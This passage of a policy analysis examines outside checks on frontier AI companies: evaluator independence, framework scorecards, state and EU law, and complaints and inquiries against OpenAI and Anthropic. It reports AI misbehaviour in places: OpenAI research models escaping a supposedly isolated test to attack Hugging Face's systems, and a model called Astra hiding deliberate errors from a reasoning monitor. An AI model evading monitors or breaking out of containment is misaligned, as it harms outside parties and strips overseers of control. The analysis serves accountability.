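OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix a problem before an assessor reveals it. Security researchers have long given software makers the same chance, and an assessor who finds a hole in OpenAI's network barriers shouldn't reveal it before it is fixed. The case for delay is much weaker when a finding wouldn't help attackers, such as a finding that a test was too easy. Delay also creates a problem specific to training. If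 a finding concerns a run with two months left and publication takes three, outsiders won't hear of it until it is too late to stop the run.

### Who chooses the reviewers

Companies pick the outsiders who examine them, so a company that wanted an easy review could look for a lenient reviewer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It gives METR the most access. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower publication rights. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

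OpenAI's agreements include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. OpenAI also screens the staff Transluce sends, checking for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides the equipment.

Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak check on OpenAI because OpenAI itself receives most of the findings.

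METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can afford to be selective, but it still needs companies to give it access.

Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, can request an external review of a risk report and has to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. No such request appears in Anthropic's log of policy changes up to late May. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report before the trust had this role, so outside reviews don't depend on it for now. The trust's role would matter more if Anthropic stopped asking for reviews or proposed a reviewer who had never disagreed with the company.

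### How much assurance each arrangement gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

METR's 2025 review belongs near the bottom of that scale, since it was brief and took most of its facts from Anthropic. METR has said that the process it used that year would not withstand a company trying to game it. The review was still valuable because Anthropic was evidently not trying to game it, since the company re-examined its own answer about training and reported that the answer might be wrong. But the public has to assume that good faith, which will be harder when a bad review could cost a company billions of dollars.

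Testing a model before release gives about the same level of assurance, and it covers only how that one model behaves during the test. The Frontier Risk Report was broader, and METR controlled the questions, but companies still supplied much of the information and could withdraw from the exercise.

METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, because a team with access to internal tools can check what managers say against the records. OpenAI's agreements fall between that and an ordinary review, with Apollo's four months offering the most opportunity to find an inconsistency. None of these arrangements comes close to the top level, because the evaluators work on the company's equipment, see the records its systems hold, and can stay only as long as the company wants them.

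The evaluator's assurance and the public's can also differ greatly, as they do for METR's heavily redacted study of research speed.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this gap matters more now than whether outsiders can verify companies' claims. Most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to work like scientists by proposing hypotheses, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, and researchers who don't profit from faster AI could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

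Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument is convincing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is young. It applies less well to factual claims, such as that a model had no internet access or that an alert reached a person within 30 minutes. An outsider with the logs can check those claims now, and OpenAI's safety argument in September failed on a claim of this kind.

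More openness would also increase the risk of theft, because each outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

None of these arrangements covers whether the company did what its framework requires, though an outsider could often determine this fairly easily. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews of compliance, with options ranging from minimal to comprehensive for who conducts the review, what they see and how much the public learns. Such reviews work best on precise clauses. A reviewer could use dated records to establish whether Anthropic published an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model required one,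 but would find it much harder to judge whether an argument was "strong".

Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, covering only procedure. None of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company has followed its Preparedness Framework, so Apollo, METR and Transluce could each conclude that a model behaved well in a run that OpenAI should have stopped under its own rules.

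## Checks from the public record: ratings, complaints and regulators

Anyone can check whether a company has kept some of its promises by comparing its safety framework with the model documentation, risk reports and incident accounts it publishes later. Comparing two versions of a policy also shows what the company has changed. These checks work well for promises with a date or a visible product, such as a report due every six months, but poorly for promises about what happens inside the company, such as monitoring every training run. If the company publishes nothing about its monitoring, outsiders can't tell whether it kept that promise.

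### Two scorecards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, the French nonprofit that modelled cyberattacks, and took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. A framework earns between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "may consider".

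Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company earned more than 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk not already on its list. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its peers would score 54%, which suggests that much stronger frameworks are feasible. That figure is probably a little too high, because the scoring is partly subjective and the highest of twelve scores will often be one where the scorers were generous.

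The order of the top two depends on how the categories are weighted. OpenAI came second with 33%. It did better than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, but Anthropic led by 49% to 35% on governance. If governance didn't count, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

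The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and chose how to weight the indicators within each. The institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

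| Company | Stelling and colleagues, framework score | Future of Life Institute, framework grade | Future of Life Institute, overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two studies rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the text of the frameworks. Meta's was more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's experts also considered safety research, test results and how each company is run.

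The ratings also differ in timing. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the ban on unsafe training, while the institute's experts graded the company after the February rewrite removed it. The experts still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework, but the institute recommends that the company reverse the change.

Both studies rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on frameworks, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because the institute took its framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI and did only the grading itself.

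### Whether a high score means a safer company

A high score from Stelling and colleagues shows that a company has committed to a lot in writing. xAI earned 75% for its commitment to publish information about risk, among the highest scores on that criterion, although the researchers note that it had released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised. A company with excellent practices and a terse framework would score badly. Because the criteria cover whether a process exists, not whether it is any good, a company could also earn high marks for a threshold far too lax to catch a dangerous model.

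The institute's index also reflects what companies do, such as the tests they run and the research they publish, so it comes closer to measuring safety. But the institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume that it is true. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and used outside testers. About five weeks after the period covered by the experts' evidence, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that the company was not monitoring. Outsiders could see the range of OpenAI's tests but not whether it ran them all safely.

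Some indicators measure neither safety nor disclosure about risk. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute itself organised that call, and a careful company could disagree with it. But these indicators have little effect on the ranking. The top four companies would stay in the same order even if the institute dropped the whole information-sharing domain, which includes both indicators.

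The ratings are more useful for finding gaps than for comparing companies with similar scores. They show that DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a full framework, so outsiders have no promise to hold them to. But readers can infer almost nothing about whether Anthropic or OpenAI is safer from the one-point difference between them in the SaferAI study.

### What the wording guarantees

A rating averages many clauses, but the decision to continue a training run may depend on one. Stelling and colleagues found several clauses that became weaker between versions of a framework. Google DeepMind once illustrated its threshold for faster AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, but later referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Outsiders can be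 certain of these changes in wording, even if they can't tell whether the company's practices also changed.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what OpenAI's April 2025 framework would let the company do. They sorted its provisions by strength, according to whether each allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, and found requests but no demands. The chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group, sets its resources and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions, but the text does not guarantee that it will.

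This is a useful account of who can overrule whom. The finding that OpenAI's framework requires nothing is less informative, because it rests partly on the framework being only a PDF file, which is true of most company policies. Coggins and colleagues also object that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" dangerous abilities, but every if-then rule permits release below its threshold. They doubt the independence of the board's safety committee because they say Sam Altman co-leads it, although he had already left it in September 2024.

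OpenAI treats its Preparedness Framework as binding. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". The framework's text partly supports this reading. It calls for a halt at the Critical level, but it also lets the company's leaders decide whether a model has reached that level.

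Even a rule that nobody could override would do little if it didn't specify how much proof is enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the tracking site AI Lab Watch, made this criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, safeguards for a model rated High should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Stein-Perlman pointed out that this standard would suit any level of ability, so it doesn't show what OpenAI will accept for a High model. Larkfield's safety case limited the chance of damage to 1 in 1,000, but under OpenAI's wording, Larkfield could have set the limit at 1 in 10 and still claimed to comply.

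The framework lists several kinds of argument that could show the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI can choose among them. One is that the model behaved well in tests. Stein-Perlman considers this weak evidence, because a model that tried to cause harm only rarely might never do so during testing. The framework also doesn't specify whether a model must be able to help nearly all novices or only one in 10,000 to reach the High threshold for biology.

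### How the law makes a framework binding

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework but lets them choose the thresholds. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow the framework. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and courts can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

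The law penalises companies for breaking promises, which also makes promises riskier to make. If Larkfield promises to test every checkpoint within seven days, it could be fined for taking eight, but it would risk little by promising to test "as appropriate". A company's lawyers will therefore tend to prefer the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues rate poorly.

Senate Bill 53 requires a company's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. But the law requires no safeguards for a training run beyond the ones the company has chosen. It also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which may exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

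OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for this law and the European rules. The framework applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal models, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. OpenAI did not plan to release the research models involved in the July incident, so anyone arguing that the company broke the framework in that incident would first have to show that the narrow provision for internal models covered them.

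New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also covers internal use through the company's own framework. A company will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The office may see more than the public does, since OpenAI's published document is only a summary of the framework it uses for this purpose. The code covers risk assessment throughout a model's life, including its development, but the duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. Recital 97, which helps interpret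 the act, also exempts some purely internal uses.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), it can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Enforceable since | Reach before release | Maximum fine |
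|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | Internal use, through the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2026 | Development of models bound for the market, with an exemption for research | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

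If Larkfield sold €10 billion of services a year, its maximum fine in Europe would be €300 million. Reaching that amount in California would take hundreds of separate violations. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, but that is no threat to a company that is still training the model or using it only internally.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of Senate Bill 53 came in early February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's documentation that it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

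A High rating in cybersecurity activated several safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, including measures against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment measures and had therefore broken the law's requirement that it follow its own framework.

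OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

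There is good evidence that the wording was ambiguous. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, almost ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman called the text unclear and noted that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. Stein-Perlman was a harsh critic of OpenAI, so it is less likely that OpenAI invented this interpretation to excuse the release. But OpenAI also had plenty of time to fix the text, and it chose to clarify the rule in the documentation for the model that the rule would have affected.

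OpenAI has a weaker case that the model lacked autonomy. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI assumed that the model had crossed the threshold for hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it was uncertain about that too. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied even under its own interpretation.

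To win a case under Senate Bill 53, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI's reading was wrong, or that its evidence about autonomy was too weak to satisfy the framework. The second claim would be hard to prove because the framework doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The complaint has no known outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

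By September, the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the newer allegations, which are simpler. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, but it published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

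Readers can work out some of the missing tiers. The top tier for cyberattacks has nearly the same wording as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, so Astra presumably belongs in it. The omission matters most for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework covers only in part. One condition for the second loss-of-control tier is that a model can reliably avoid detection, including by software that reads its reasoning. OpenAI's experiments showed Astra hiding most of its deliberate errors from such a monitor when asked to. That isn't enough to place Astra in the second tier, because the model must also match a human expert on long, complex tasks, but the question was open enough that OpenAI should have published an answer.

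An outsider also can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately or never assigned them. The company might have broken a duty to disclose its assessments if it did assign them, and it would have skipped a step in its own framework if it didn't. The state could find out by asking for the records.

### Where the official inquiries stand

Officials have responded faster to the Hugging Face attack than to the complaints about frameworks. In a letter of 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment really was isolated. According to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, the states believed the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

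California went further, suing OpenAI in mid-November. The state had served the company with a subpoena on 29 September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety.

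A public nuisance claim concerns harm or danger to the community, so the state could win one even if OpenAI followed its framework exactly in July. The deception claim depends more on OpenAI's public statements, and the framework could be evidence of what the company led people to expect. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate AI developers. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports at the start of October that an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. In the middle of that month, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic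 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that by the end of October the agency was still gathering evidence and was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. An inquiry like this could make even a voluntary framework matter legally, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers.

The European Commission is at an earlier stage. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

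The companies may have a strong defence. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the AI Act exempts such tests as research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The unreleased research models behind most of the July attack seem to fit this exemption well.

One reply is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real computers. But OpenAI had intended to run the test in isolation, and calling an accidental escape a real-world test would be a stretch. A better reply is that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to address systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. This duty would mean very little if everything before release were exempt.

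The two articles are consistent if the law covers a model's earlier development once the model is released. The Commission could then ask how OpenAI had trained and tested any model it sells in Europe, including what went wrong before release. It would still have no power over a research model that the company uses only internally, even if that model breaks into someone else's servers.
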